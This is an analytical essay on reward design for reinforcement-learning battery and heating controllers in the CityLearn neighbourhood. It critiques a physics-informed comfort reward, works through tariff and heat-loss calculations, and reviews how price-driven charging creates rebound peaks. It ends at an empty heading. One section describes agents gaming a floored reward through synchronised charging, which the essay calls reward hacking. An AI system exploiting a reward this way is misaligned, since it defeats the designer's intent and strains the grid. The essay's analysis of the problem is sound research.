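| PIRS | 1.150 ± 0.035 | 1.134 ± 0.034 | 1.081 ± 0.028 | 1.775 ± 0.069 | 1.063 ± 0.058 |

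The energy-only agents produced 53% more ramping and a 51% higher daily peak than the manual agents. They also used more electricity than the manual and PIRS agents, although saving electricity was their only goal, which suggests that their training was far from finished.

The naive comfort agents did slightly worse still, but on every measure the gap was smaller than their standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't distinguish these two rewards.

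The manual agents had the best average on all five measures. They were the only agents to beat the rule-based controller on any measure, with a daily peak 3.7% lower. Zaregarizi and Yavari write that PIRS matches the manual reward on cost and carbon within one standard deviation. But the differences, 0.038 and 0.042, are slightly larger than the PIRS agents' standard deviations and about three times those of the manual agents. On ramping, the manual agents lead by 0.227, more than three times either group's standard deviation, so the choice of random seeds is unlikely to explain the gap.

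### Does comfort explain the smoother load?

Zaregarizi and Yavari conclude that basing the reward on comfort physics steers learning towards smoother loads, even early in training. They report that PIRS reduced ramping by up to 28% and the daily peak by up to 29% relative to rewards without such physics. Both figures are relative to the naive comfort reward, and the reductions relative to the energy-only reward are 25% and 27%.

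Agents trained with the manual reward, which uses a simple thermostat band instead of the physical model, had less ramping and lower peaks than the PIRS agents. If the physical model were what smoothed the load, the result should have been the opposite.

None of the four rewards contains a term for ramps or peaks, so none is grid-aware by the definition used here. The grid term penalizes electricity use more when the price is high, but while the price is constant, a smooth load and a jagged one receive the same penalty if they use the same energy.

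A more basic problem is that the agents could not affect comfort. The dataset contains no indoor temperatures, so Zaregarizi and Yavari calculated comfort from the outdoor temperature. On a 31 °C afternoon, the naive comfort term is zero whether the battery charges, discharges or stays idle. The other comfort terms also depend on the weather and not on the agent's actions.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding a reward of this kind doesn't change which policy is best. They call a variable exogenous if its future doesn't depend on the agent's actions. When a reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that the agent can influence, the total expected reward splits in the same way. For the PIRS reward, the total under a policy π is

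J(π) = 0.60 × E(π) + 0.20 × G(π) + K

where E and G are the discounted totals of the energy and grid terms and K is the weighted total of the comfort scores. K depends only on the weather file, so it is the same for every policy. If one policy beats another by 5 points without the comfort term, it also beats it by 5 points with the term. SAC's entropy bonus doesn't alter this, because K is still the same for every policy.

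The manual reward has the same formula with a different K. If the code follows the published description, the two rewards have the same best policy, so replacing the thermostat band with PMV did not change what the agent should do.

### The defence of outdoor temperature

Zaregarizi and Yavari call the substitution a deliberate first approximation. They argue that outdoor temperature is the strongest single measurement available at every step because the agent's actions and the heating and cooling equipment link outdoor conditions to indoor ones. They also argue that the comparison between manual and PIRS remains valid because both use the same substitute. They accept that the substitution exaggerates discomfort in the hottest and coldest months.

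An agent can learn about comfort from a reward only if the score changes when the agent makes the room more or less comfortable. Outdoor temperature may well help predict indoor temperature, but the agent cannot change it. Using it in place of indoor temperature in both rewards treats them equally, but leaves the agent unable to influence either comfort term.

Measured indoor temperatures wouldn't have solved the problem in this dataset either, because the agent controls only the batteries. In the competition forum post *Actions in the schema.json file*, a participant, VanK, asked whether the missing heating and cooling controls would appear in later phases. According to the reply, the smart meters had recorded heating and cooling together with all other electricity use. The simulator therefore treats them as part of a fixed load that it must always supply, and the controls for heating, cooling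 and hot-water storage are off in all three phases.

Nweye, Sankaranarayanan and Nagy (2023), who built the simulated neighbourhood, also treated comfort as fixed in *MERLIN*, an earlier experiment on all 17 houses. They assumed that the occupants were as comfortable as possible if they received the electricity they had actually used. Under that assumption, an agent that only charges and discharges a battery has no effect on comfort.

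Zaregarizi and Yavari propose repeating the experiment in a version of CityLearn linked to EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, or in a real building with indoor sensors. CityLearn's second version models indoor temperature, so it could also provide a test without EnergyPlus. In one example from *CityLearn v2*, Nweye and colleagues trained a SAC agent to run a heat pump for cooling and increased the penalty for overcooling. Tripling the penalty cut electricity use by 3% and overcooling by half, but insufficient cooling rose by 20%. Larger penalties cut electricity use by up to 12% but nearly doubled the discomfort from rooms that were too warm. The comfort term affected behaviour in this example because the agent could change the temperature.

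Such a test would still have to account for the limits of PMV in homes. Nweye and colleagues note that PMV doesn't capture the preferences and habits researchers observe in residential buildings, and they instead model how occupants override their thermostats.

Zaregarizi and Yavari list two further limitations. They used a single central agent, so the results may differ when several agents learn at once, and they kept training deliberately short.

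### How can two equivalent rewards give different results?

The manual and PIRS agents should have been learning the same task, but their ramping differed by 0.227. Agents can learn at different speeds under two rewards that have the same best policy, so these two may have been at different stages of learning after 50,000 steps.

One possible cause is the average level of the comfort term. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of adding the same constant to every reward. The best policy stays the same, but the constant has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of expected reward. A positive constant makes untried actions look worse than they are, so the agent tends to stick with what it has tried. A negative constant makes untried actions look better,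 which encourages exploration.

The effect can be large because the constant accumulates over future hours. With PIRS's discount factor of 0.99, adding b to every hourly reward raises the long-run total by b / (1 − 0.99), or 100b. If the PMV score averaged 0.5, its weight of 0.20 would add an average of 0.1 to each hourly reward, and therefore about 10 to the long-run total. SAC's critics would have to learn this extra 10 before their estimates were accurate.

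The manual reward's comfort term is a penalty, while the PMV term is normally a positive score. By Sun and colleagues' reasoning, the manual agents would explore more and the PIRS agents less, which could explain why the manual agents were ahead. This is a conjecture, because Zaregarizi and Yavari don't give the exact formula for the manual penalty and didn't test different constants.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how much initial estimates can matter. An agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with extra rewards that guided it towards the goal without changing the best policy. It learned the route quickly when every initial estimate was zero, but failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when they were all set to 1 or all set to −1.

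Müller and Kudenko also point out that a constant isn't always harmless. If the agent's actions can end an episode early, a positive constant gives it a reason to keep going and a negative one a reason to stop. This doesn't apply to PIRS, where every episode lasts a full year whatever the agent does.

The comfort term can also slow learning because it varies with the weather. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network whose controller tries to reduce the number of customers with slow connections. That number depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, so the controller needs many trials to learn whether a change in settings helped. Similarly, in PIRS, a mild afternoon raises the reward whether the battery decision was good or bad. The agent observes the outdoor temperature and can learn to allow for it, but this takes training. PMV and the thermostat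 band give different scores for the same weather, so one may obscure the effect of the agent's actions more than the other.

### Which comparisons remain informative?

Manual and PIRS have the same best policy, but their results differ by 0.227 for ramping and 0.100 for the daily peak. These differences give a rough measure of how far results can move when the best policy stays the same. The gaps between energy-only and manual are 0.813 and 0.492, or 3.6 and 4.9 times as large. The energy-only agents also did worse than the PIRS agents, by 0.586 on ramping and 0.392 on the daily peak. These gaps are probably too large to come only from the kind of learning effect that separates manual from PIRS, although another change to the reward could disturb learning more.

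Naive comfort and PIRS differ in their weights as well as in the physics, so comparing them does not directly isolate the effect of the physics, although Zaregarizi and Yavari write that it does. PIRS gives the grid term twice as much weight as naive comfort does, and it gives the energy term less weight. The energy-only reward differs from the manual and PIRS rewards in all three weights.

Since the comfort terms can't affect the best policy, only the weights on energy and price matter. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, apart from the balance with SAC's entropy bonus, so the four objectives differ in the ratio of price weight to energy weight. That ratio is zero for energy-only, 14% for naive comfort, and 33% for both manual and PIRS. The manual and PIRS agents, whose rewards have the highest ratio, also put the least strain on the grid.

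A calculation with the neighbourhood's tariff shows why this ratio could matter. *MERLIN*, by Nweye and colleagues, uses a price of $0.54 per kWh from 4 to 9 PM on summer weekdays and $0.21 at other hours, with batteries that return 90% of the energy they take in. Suppose that, before weighting, the energy term subtracts 1 for each kilowatt-hour and the grid term subtracts the price divided by $0.54, though PIRS may scale its terms differently. The agent can buy 1 kWh at $0.21, store it, and use the remaining 0.9 kWh between 4 and 9 PM.

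| Reward | Penalty for buying 1 kWh at a cheap hour | Penalty avoided in the evening | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-only | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Naive comfort | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Manual and PIRS | 0.68 | 0.72 | +0.04 |

Under these assumptions, only the manual and PIRS rewards give the agent a reason to buy power early and draw less from the grid in the evening. Naive comfort includes a price term, but its weight is too small to make up for the battery's losses. The weights alone could therefore have produced the two groups in the results, with no contribution from comfort.

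That explanation also lacks a direct test. One test would be to train another group of agents with weights of 0.60 for energy, 0 for comfort and 0.20 for the grid term. If they performed about as well as the manual and PIRS agents, the comfort term would be unnecessary. Training a further group with an explicit ramp penalty would show how much of the remaining ramping such a penalty could remove.

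*MERLIN* already shows that agents can smooth this neighbourhood's load without a comfort term. Nweye and colleagues gave each of the 17 houses its own SAC agent and trained it for ten simulated years. The reward depended on electricity cost, with a larger penalty for buying power while the battery still held energy and a penalty for exporting before it was full. Ramping fell by more than 50% and the daily peak by more than 25% compared with a rule-based controller. That controller was a weak baseline because it charged all the batteries at the same time each morning and made the neighbourhood's peak higher than it was without batteries. But the agents also reduced ramping and peaks compared with the same houses without batteries.

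## Would a well-trained energy-only agent still strain the grid?

The energy-only agents in Zaregarizi and Yavari's experiment were trained only to keep electricity use low, but they used 20% more electricity than the rule-based controller. The rule-based controller would therefore have scored higher on the energy-only reward than the agents trained on it, unless the reward counts exports very differently from the KPI.

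The steep ramps in that experiment therefore have two possible causes. An energy-only objective may permit or even favour ramps, in which case a better-trained agent would still produce them. Or the agents may not have learned their objective, in which case more training should shrink the ramps without any change to the reward. A designer who mistakes one cause for the other could add a ramp penalty when the agent only needs more training, or keep training when the reward needs another term.

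### What the agents failed to learn

The policies they missed are simple. With battery losses, the best policy under a signed reward is to leave the battery idle. Under a clipped reward, no policy beats storing every solar surplus and using it as soon as the house needs power. Neither policy needs a forecast or charges from the grid.

The agents controlled only the batteries, so the batteries must have lost the extra electricity in charging or never usefully returned it. Both versions of the reward penalise this waste, so more training should have reduced it, and probably much of the ramping too.

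An agent may miss such a simple policy because storage delays the reward. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, which discusses a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. An agent pays for energy when it charges the storage and benefits only when it discharges it, perhaps many hours later, so during training it has to work out which of its earlier actions earned the benefit.

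The discount factor adds to the difficulty. Lademann and colleagues want it to cover at least the daily electricity price cycle, but they note that uncertainty about the future favours a shorter view. The factory controller's developers tried several discount factors and compared the results by undiscounted reward. Zaregarizi and Yavari used 0.99 per hour. At that rate, if a battery takes in 1 kWh at noon and returns 0.9 kWh at 8 PM, the agent values the return at 0.83 kWh, so it treats a 10% loss as a 17% loss.

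Zaregarizi and Yavari call their short training an "early-learning" phase and argue that the quality of the reward matters most at this stage. They may be right, but then their result is about which rewards help an agent learn quickly, and it doesn't establish what an energy-only agent would do once it had learned.

### Could Soft Actor-Critic's randomness cause the ramps?

The entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) could lead to erratic charging wherever different actions earn almost the same energy-only reward. This is a hypothesis, since Zaregarizi and Yavari didn't vary the bonus, but the possible size of the effect can be roughly calculated.

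Under SAC's objective, the ideal policy picks each action with a probability density proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total reward the agent expects to follow from the action and α is the weight on entropy. For a battery with 90% efficiency and a signed energy-only reward, charging at the full power of 2.5 kW for an hour will eventually waste 0.25 kWh, so Q is 0.25 lower than for staying idle. If α is 1, the agent charges at full power 78% as often as it stays idle, because exp(−0.25) = 0.78. If α is 0.05, that figure falls below 1%. A substantial ramp penalty would widen the difference in Q between the two actions, making the agent's choice less random.

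Zaregarizi and Yavari used the software's automatic setting for α, which raises or lowers it during training until the policy's average entropy meets a target, by default −1 for each action. On a scale from −1 (full discharge) to 1 (full charge), a bell-shaped distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09. For a 2.5 kW battery, that is 0.22 kW, and the random part of the action would change by an average of 0.25 kW from one hour to the next.

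By comparison, the load of the house in the six-hour example changes by an average of 1.4 kW per hour with its battery idle. If five batteries had independent noise, the noise would partly cancel out, and their combined random changes would average 0.56 kW instead of 1.25 kW. Noise of this size would make a smooth load noticeably rougher, but it seems too small to more than double a whole district's ramping. It would also waste only about 0.2 kWh per battery per day, which is unlikely to explain a 20% increase in electricity use.

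The effect could be larger in some hours than others, since the entropy target applies to average entropy. The agent's actions can be precise when the reward depends strongly on them and almost random when it doesn't. The bonus may also have an indirect effect, because SAC's critics estimate the value of stored energy assuming the agent will keep acting partly at random. They may therefore undervalue a plan that requires careful discharging later.

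A trained SAC agent can either draw each action at random from its policy or always take the policy's mean action. Zaregarizi and Yavari don't state which their agents did. Running the same agents both ways would be an easy test of where the ramps come from. If the ramps come directly from the entropy bonus, they should mostly disappear when the agents use their mean actions, but if they remain, the agents have learned to make them.

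### An earlier case with four other algorithms

In the master's thesis *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, Atrazhev (2023) found similarly rough loads in the same five homes without using SAC. Each home's battery had its own agent, and Atrazhev trained the agents with four algorithms. Agents learn independently in IA2C and IPPO, while in MAA2C and MAPPO they act separately but learn with a central critic. Atrazhev ran each algorithm once with individual rewards and once with a joint reward for the whole group.

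The agents earned reward for saving money and cutting carbon emissions compared with having no battery. This reward has no term for ramps or peaks, although it isn't energy-only. Atrazhev compared the agents with two rule-based controllers and an agent that acted at random. All figures below are ratios to the results for the same homes without batteries, and the peak is the highest load in the whole test.

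| Controller | Cost | Electricity use | Ramping | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 1.041 | 1.081 | 1.081 | 0.992 |
| Basic rules | 1.085 | 1.249 | 1.162 | 1.052 |
| IPPO, joint | 1.196 | 1.441 | 3.634 | 2.549 |
| IPPO, individual | 1.234 | 1.466 | 3.225 | 1.820 |
| IA2C, joint | 1.329 | 1.513 | 3.567 | 2.356 |
| MAPPO, joint | 1.351 | 1.482 | 3.033 | 1.612 |
| MAA2C, joint | 1.363 | 1.474 | 2.966 | 1.694 |
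| MAA2C, individual | 1.371 | 1.508 | 2.865 | 1.485 |
| MAPPO, individual | 1.378 | 1.541 | 3.359 | 1.801 |
| IA2C, individual | 1.384 | 1.515 | 3.166 | 1.589 |
| Random | 1.718 | 1.791 | 3.538 | 1.549 |

Every learned agent raised electricity costs by 20% to 38% compared with having no battery. Their ramping was 2.9 to 3.6 times the no-battery level, about the same as the random agent's. At first, this looks like a failure to learn, because an agent that did nothing would have scored 1 in every column.

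But the agents had learned something, since all eight had lower costs than the random agent. The one with the lowest cost, IPPO with a joint reward, had the worst peak and the worst ramping of any controller in the table. If training failure alone explained the strain on the grid, the agents with the lowest costs should also have had some of the best peak and ramping results.

Among the eight learned agents, those with lower costs tended to have higher peaks. The rank correlation between low cost and high peak is 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two random rankings of eight items would be correlated at least this strongly, in either direction, slightly less than 5% of the time. The evidence is weak because the eight agents are pairs of runs with four related algorithms, and the results table gives one value for each agent with no spread between runs. Without the two IPPO agents,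 the correlation falls to 0.49. Across all eight, the correlation is 0.50 between low cost and high ramping, and 0.40 between low electricity use and a high peak. The last correlation is the weakest, but it is the most relevant here because an energy-only agent would be trying to lower electricity use.

### How Atrazhev's reward favours synchronised charging

Atrazhev suspected that the reward function was poorly suited to shifting load, and the published formula supports that suspicion. Each agent's reward is

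R = max(own saving + district saving, 0)

where both savings are relative to having no battery. Atrazhev set the floor at zero so that the reward would resemble the one in a foraging game from another part of the thesis, where agents receive occasional rewards and no penalties.

Because of the floor, the agent receives no penalty for charging a battery, even when the full cycle loses money. Suppose two houses each draw a steady 3 kW at $0.20 per kWh, ignoring carbon. A battery that charges at 2.5 kW for an hour adds $0.50 to its house's bill. With 90% efficiency, it can return 2.25 kWh in the next hour and save $0.45, so the house loses 5 cents on the cycle.

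| Schedule over two hours | District load (kW) | Change in district's bill | Reward for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both batteries idle | 6, 6 | $0 | 0 |
| One charges while the other discharges | 6.25, 6.25 | +$0.10 | 0.40 |
| Both charge, then both discharge | 11, 1.5 | +$0.10 | 1.35 |

When the batteries take turns, one house charges while its neighbour discharges, so the charging cost reduces the district saving for that hour. When they charge together, all the losses fall in one hour and the floor removes them. The synchronised schedule therefore earns more than three times the reward, although its peak is nearly twice as high and it saves nobody money. Leaving the batteries idle would have been cheapest, but it earns the lowest possible reward.

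This is reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues define it, and it would explain why the learned agents used 44% to 54% more electricity than homes without batteries. It could also explain why seven of the eight learned agents had a higher peak than the random agent, whose batteries charged at unrelated times. The two highest peaks came from agents with a joint reward.

This explanation is untested, since Atrazhev didn't train the same agents without the floor. The agents may also have charged together because they were all responding to the same electricity prices. But if the floor is responsible, Atrazhev tested an objective that favours ramps, and the results are little evidence about an ordinary reward for saving energy or money.

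Atrazhev's results also help interpret Zaregarizi and Yavari's ratios, which are relative to CityLearn's built-in rules rather than an idle battery. If those rules performed like one of the two rule-based controllers in the table above, the energy-only agents used 30% to 50% more electricity than the same homes without batteries, and their ramping was 2.6 to 2.7 times as high. This conversion is rough because the two studies used different versions of the simulator, but by this estimate the energy-only agents performed similarly to Atrazhev's and much worse than an idle battery.

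### Why heating is different

A well-trained energy-only agent has little reason to make a battery cause ramps, but it does have one with heating. The reason follows from how buildings lose heat. Write T for the indoor temperature, T_out for the outdoor temperature, Q for the heating power, U for the heat the building loses per hour for each degree of difference, and C for the heat needed to warm it by one degree. Then

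C × dT/dt = Q − U × (T − T_out)

If the building starts and ends the night at the same temperature, the heat stored in it hasn't changed, so the heating must supply as much heat as the building lost. That loss equals U times the indoor-outdoor temperature difference, added up over the night. A building that is cooler at any point in the night therefore needs less heat in total.

Suppose the rooms have to be back at 20 °C by 6 AM. Some of the heat added at 2 AM leaks out over the next four hours, so reaching 20 °C takes less heat if it is added at 5 AM. To save the most heat, the agent should switch the heating off in the evening, wait as long as possible, and then run it at full power. The agent needs a comfort requirement, either in the reward or in a limit on its actions, because an energy-only agent without one would never switch the heating back on.

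The table applies this to an example house with U = 0.2 kW per degree and C = 4 kWh per degree, over an eight-hour night when it is 0 °C outdoors. The house has a heat pump that can supply up to 6 kW of heat and gives 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. An electric resistance heater, which gives one unit of heat per unit of electricity, supplies anything above 6 kW.

| Schedule from 10 PM to 6 AM | Lowest indoor temperature (°C) | Heat (kWh) | Electricity (kWh) | Peak electric load (kW) |
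|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20 °C | 20.0 | 32.0 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| Off, then 6 kW of heat for 5.0 hours | 17.2 | 29.8 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Off, then 10 kW of heat for 2.8 hours | 15.4 | 28.3 | 18.1 | 6.4 |

Letting the house cool and then running the heat pump at its limit saves 7% of the electricity but raises the peak by half. An energy-only agent with a comfort requirement should learn to do this, and better training would make it do so more precisely. It should not learn the fastest recovery, which needs the least heat but uses 41% more electricity than a constant temperature because it runs the resistance heater. In a house with only resistance heating, electricity use equals heat, so the fastest recovery would be the best policy under an energy-only objective.

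The calculation treats the heat pump's efficiency as constant. A heat pump is least efficient when it is coldest outside, which is often in the hours before dawn, so a real one would save less by waiting.

### Evidence from thermostats

Many homes already follow this kind of schedule without a learned agent. A thermostat setback lowers the temperature while people are asleep or away, usually to save energy, and the heating then has to warm the rooms again.

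The best recent measurements come from *Field Performance of High-Performance High-Capacity Heat Pumps*, a field study by Bush, Larson and colleagues in the northwestern United States. They asked 14 households to lower their thermostats by 3–5 °F (about 2–3 °C) for eight hours every day in January 2025, and to keep a fixed temperature in February. Average power at 6 AM was nearly twice as high with the setback. The combined load of the 14 homes regularly exceeded 50 kW in the second half of January, but peaked at about 47 kW in February, even though that peak came on a much colder day than any in January.

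The setback also failed to save energy. Bush and colleagues found that the homes used about the same amount or more with it, and Bonneville Power Administration's *High-Performance High-Capacity Heat Pump Summary* reports an increase of about 6% from the same field study. This happened because the backup resistance heaters switched on during the morning recovery, even when the heat pump could have warmed the home without them. In two homes, the average load in the recovery hours exceeded 10 kW in January, compared with about 2 kW at the same time of day in February.

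These homes therefore resemble the bottom row of the table above. They show how large a recovery peak can be, but an agent that had properly learned to save energy would have avoided the resistance heaters and so most of the peak. The comparison also uses two different months and a small group of volunteers, though the colder weather in February should have worked against the result.

Saving energy can raise peak load, as a simulation by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found. Allen (2025), in *ComStock Measure Scenario Documentation*, modelled a shop in Cody, Wyoming, with a heat pump and backup resistance heating. Reducing the overnight thermostat setback from 8 °F to 2 °F raised the shop's annual electricity use by 4.6% but cut its monthly peak in most months, including by 29% in March and 18% in January. Given these two options, an agent rewarded only for saving energy would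 choose the 8 °F setback, which had the higher peak in most months.

The size of the conflict depends heavily on the weather. In February, when it was sometimes too cold for the heat pump to run, the smaller setback reduced the peak by only 2.7%. For a similar shop in Phoenix, Arizona, changing the setback made almost no difference. Allen also mentions a monitoring study from central Florida, where setbacks of 3 °F or more raised a home's heating demand by about 35% during the utility's peak hour, between 7 and 8 on a winter morning. The study estimated that these setbacks added 300 MW to the utility's peak.

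Researchers at Cornell University found a similar pattern in data from smart thermostats. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than in earlier estimates, which had left out the recovery from automated night setbacks. Max Zhang, one of the researchers, told Utility Dive that this wasn't yet a problem because few homes had heat pumps, but would become one as more households switched to electric heating. About 40% of US households had a smart thermostat at the time, according to Rives (2022).

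A programmed setback doesn't always produce a peak, because a well-insulated house in a mild climate may barely cool overnight. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed nine years of data from 1,263 thermostats in California. The largest group of households, 63.4% of the sample, kept the factory schedules. Their homes generally stayed warmer than the night setting, so the heating didn't need to run at full power in the morning. Only 2.2% were in a group that let the house cool by 5–7 °F at night.

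Some designers have assumed that a controller designed only to save money and keep people comfortable won't limit these peaks enough. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house in a cold climate* (2024) describes a controller that plans ahead using a model of the house. The local utility didn't charge for peak demand, but the designers still gave the controller a penalty of $0.80 per kilowatt of daily peak to discourage use of the backup resistance heater.

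### A test that would separate the causes

Neither Atrazhev nor Zaregarizi and Yavari compared their agents with the best possible score on the agents' own reward. That comparison is the natural place to start, because it measures how much an agent has left to learn. For the house with a 4 kWh battery and a clipped energy-only reward, researchers could find the best score by minimising

F = max(E_1, 0) + … + max(E_n, 0), where E_t = L_t + c_t − d_t

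L_t is the load without the battery, and c_t and d_t are the energy the battery takes in and gives out in hour t, each between 0 and 2.5 kWh. The stored energy s_t must stay between 0 and 4 kWh, follow s_(t+1) = s_t + 0.9c_t − d_t, and end at its starting value. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly even for a full year of hourly data.

The next step is to hold F at its minimum and find the lowest and highest ramping among the tied schedules. Another linear programme can find the lowest. Finding the highest is harder because maximising a sum of absolute values requires a mixed-integer solver, and researchers might have to work through the year a week at a time. For the example house, ramping across the tied schedules ranges from 0.6 to 4.8 kW.

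An agent that uses close to the minimum energy and has 4 kW of ramping has learned its objective. Its ramping is a flaw in the reward, which scores that schedule the same as a smoother one. An agent with 20 kW of ramping has not learned its objective, because that is far outside the range for minimum-energy schedules. No trained agent will match the minimum exactly, so the search for that range should include every schedule within, say, 1% of it. With a signed reward and losses, there are no tied schedules to search.

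The researchers would then train agents for different lengths of time, such as 50,000, 200,000 and 1 million steps (about 6, 23 and 114 simulated years), and report energy use and ramping for each. If both fall with longer training, the ramps came from incomplete training. If energy use approaches the minimum while ramping stays high or rises, the objective permits or favours ramping. Running each trained agent with both randomly sampled and mean actions would show how much of the ramping comes from SAC's randomness.

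The same homes without batteries should be the baseline. Another group of agents should train on the energy-only reward plus a ramp penalty, with all other settings unchanged. If they also have high ramping after 50,000 steps, the problem at that stage is learning, since their reward covers ramps. If their ramping falls quickly while their energy use stays the same, the penalty is worth adding whatever the original cause. Five random seeds per group should be enough to detect large differences. With the spread that Zaregarizi and Yavari found among their energy-only agents, the difference in ramping between two groups of five would have a standard error of about 0.08.

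The test should also include homes where the agent controls the heating and must keep to a fixed minimum temperature during the day. With more training, a battery agent with a signed reward should cause less ramping, but a heating agent should cause more, because it learns to wait longer before warming the house.

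## Do rewards based on price or carbon avoid new peaks?

A designer can influence when an agent uses electricity by including the price in its reward. A cost-only reward subtracts p_t × E_t in each hour, where p_t is the price and E_t is net consumption. Suppose electricity costs $0.20 per kWh at noon and $0.50 in the evening. The agent loses 1.10 in reward if the house draws 3 kWh at noon and 1 kWh in the evening, and 1.70 if those amounts are reversed. An energy-only reward would be the same in both cases because the house uses 4 kWh in total. A carbon-only reward has the same form as a cost-only reward, with the carbon intensity of grid electricity in place of the price.

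A price-based reward also gives an agent a reason to charge a battery from the grid, which an energy-only reward does not. Ignoring battery wear, an agent rewarded only for cutting cost should charge a battery that returns 90% of its energy whenever a later price is more than 11% above the current one.

The first few agents that shift their consumption to cheap hours usually help the grid, because prices tend to be low when demand is low or solar output is high. But every agent in the neighbourhood receives the same prices and chooses the same hours. When enough agents shift, they create a rebound peak.

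### Twenty houses and one cheap hour

On a hypothetical street of 20 houses behind one transformer, load peaks at 40 kW in the evening and falls to 10 kW at night. Some houses have an electric car that needs 7 kWh a night and charges at 7 kW, so it can finish in an hour. In the five hours from midnight, electricity costs 12, 11, 10, 11 and 12 cents per kWh. Each car's agent minimises its own cost, so every car charges from 2 to 3 AM.

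| Cars | Peak night load if all charge at 2 AM (kW) | Peak night load if spread evenly over five hours (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 17 |
| 10 | 80 | 24 |
| 20 | 150 | 38 |

Four cars would bring the load at 2 AM to 38 kW, just under the evening peak, and a fifth would push it over. With a car at every house, the night load is nearly four times the old peak. The street could charge all 20 cars without a new peak by spreading them out, but this would cost the average car 8.4 cents more per night, so agents rewarded only for cutting cost would not do it. They would make the same choice even if the third hour were cheaper by only a hundredth of a cent.

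Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, gives the general condition. If prices are fixed in advance, a new peak appears when

X × P > B_max − B_c

where X is the number of batteries or cars, P is the charging power of each, B_max is the old peak, and B_c is the load in the cheapest hour without them. For the street, 7X must exceed 30. Hirth applies the formula to a simulated German neighbourhood of 100 households with 4 kW batteries, an old peak of 169 kW and a load of 78 kW in the critical hour. There the threshold is 23 batteries, and 50 batteries produce a peak of 278 kW. A battery's capacity affects how long the new peak lasts but not its height.

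### Cars and heat pumps on a rural network

Hein, Wagner and colleagues tested this effect in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (October 2026), using a model of a German rural network with 99 connections and one transformer. They used a linear programme rather than learned agents to find the cheapest one-week schedule for each car and heat pump, with perfect knowledge of prices and no information about the neighbours. In the main winter case, 30% of connections had a car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels.

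| Winter week | Peak load on transformer (% of its rating) |
|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38 |
| Cars start at random times around 6 PM | 79 |
| All cars start at 6 PM or on later arrival | 138 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253 |

All three cases with cars involved the same trips and the same amount of energy bought. Charging to minimise cost strained the transformer far more than plugging in at 6 PM, when households already use the most electricity. The voltage at the end of the network's longest branch dropped to 87% of its nominal value, below the permitted minimum of 90%.

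Heat pumps that follow prices raise the peak further because they run in the same hours that the cars charge. Adding heat pumps to another 30% of connections raised the peak by about 110 percentage points under cost minimisation, but by only about 10 points when the heat pumps ran as the houses needed heat. Hein and colleagues chose powerful, identical heat pumps as a stress test, but varying their power, efficiency and heat storage lowered the peak by only 1–3%.

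When the main case was repeated with prices from 208 different weeks, cost minimisation produced a higher peak than either unoptimised schedule in every winter, spring and autumn week. In 16 of 52 summer weeks, starting every car at 6 PM produced a higher peak than cost minimisation, mostly when electricity was cheapest around midday. The random schedule uses a single draw of start times, but the gap of 174 percentage points is too large for that to matter much.

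### What happens when charging moves the price

The prices in that simulation stay the same however much the cars charge. This is realistic for one village, whose cars are too few to affect a national market. But if cars in every village charge in the cheapest hour, national demand in that hour rises, more expensive power plants have to run, and the hour stops being the cheapest.

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 38 simulations of price-responsive cars and found that 34 left out this feedback. It then simulated 100 German households for 2025 with and without the feedback. The simulation again used optimisation, with each household minimising its electricity bill with perfect foresight within each month. The cars have 60 kWh batteries, charge at 11 kW and can feed power back to the house or the grid.

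To include the feedback, Hirth makes the wholesale price rise with the cube of residual load (national demand minus wind and solar output, adjusted for storage and trade). The simulation assumes 190,000 identical neighbourhoods. If half of all households have a price-optimised car, there are 9.5 million such cars, with a combined charging power of 105 gigawatts (GW). The model then finds prices at which no household could save money by changing its schedule.

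A companion study, *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), does the same for home batteries of 8 kWh and 4 kW. It reviews 18 earlier battery simulations and finds that none included the feedback. Both studies define the peak as the average load in the highest 1% of hours.

| Result | Fixed prices | Prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Car ownership at which the import peak passes its starting level | 5–10% of households | about 35% |
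| Import peak with cars in 50% of households | +260% | +5% |
| Export peak with cars in 50% of households | +115% | −6% |
| Battery ownership at which the import peak passes its starting level | 15–20% | never |
| Import peak with batteries in 50% of households | +83% | −6% |
| Hours a year in which all batteries run at full power in the same direction | 169 | 7 |

With this feedback, the fleet's charging raises the price in the cheapest hours until several hours cost the same, so the fleet can charge at lower power for longer. Smaller price differences also make trading with the grid less profitable, and each battery's behaviour then depends more on its own household's consumption and solar output. The average correlation between two batteries' hourly behaviour falls from 0.88 to 0.54.

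Hirth's 5% figure for cars adjusts for the 18% rise in electricity consumption that the cars cause, so a peak that grew by 18% would count as no change. Without the adjustment, the import peak rises by about a quarter, and the transformer has to carry that larger load. The starting level also includes some electric cars, because 20 of the 100 households already have one that charges regardless of price.

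### When responsive prices still allow a new peak

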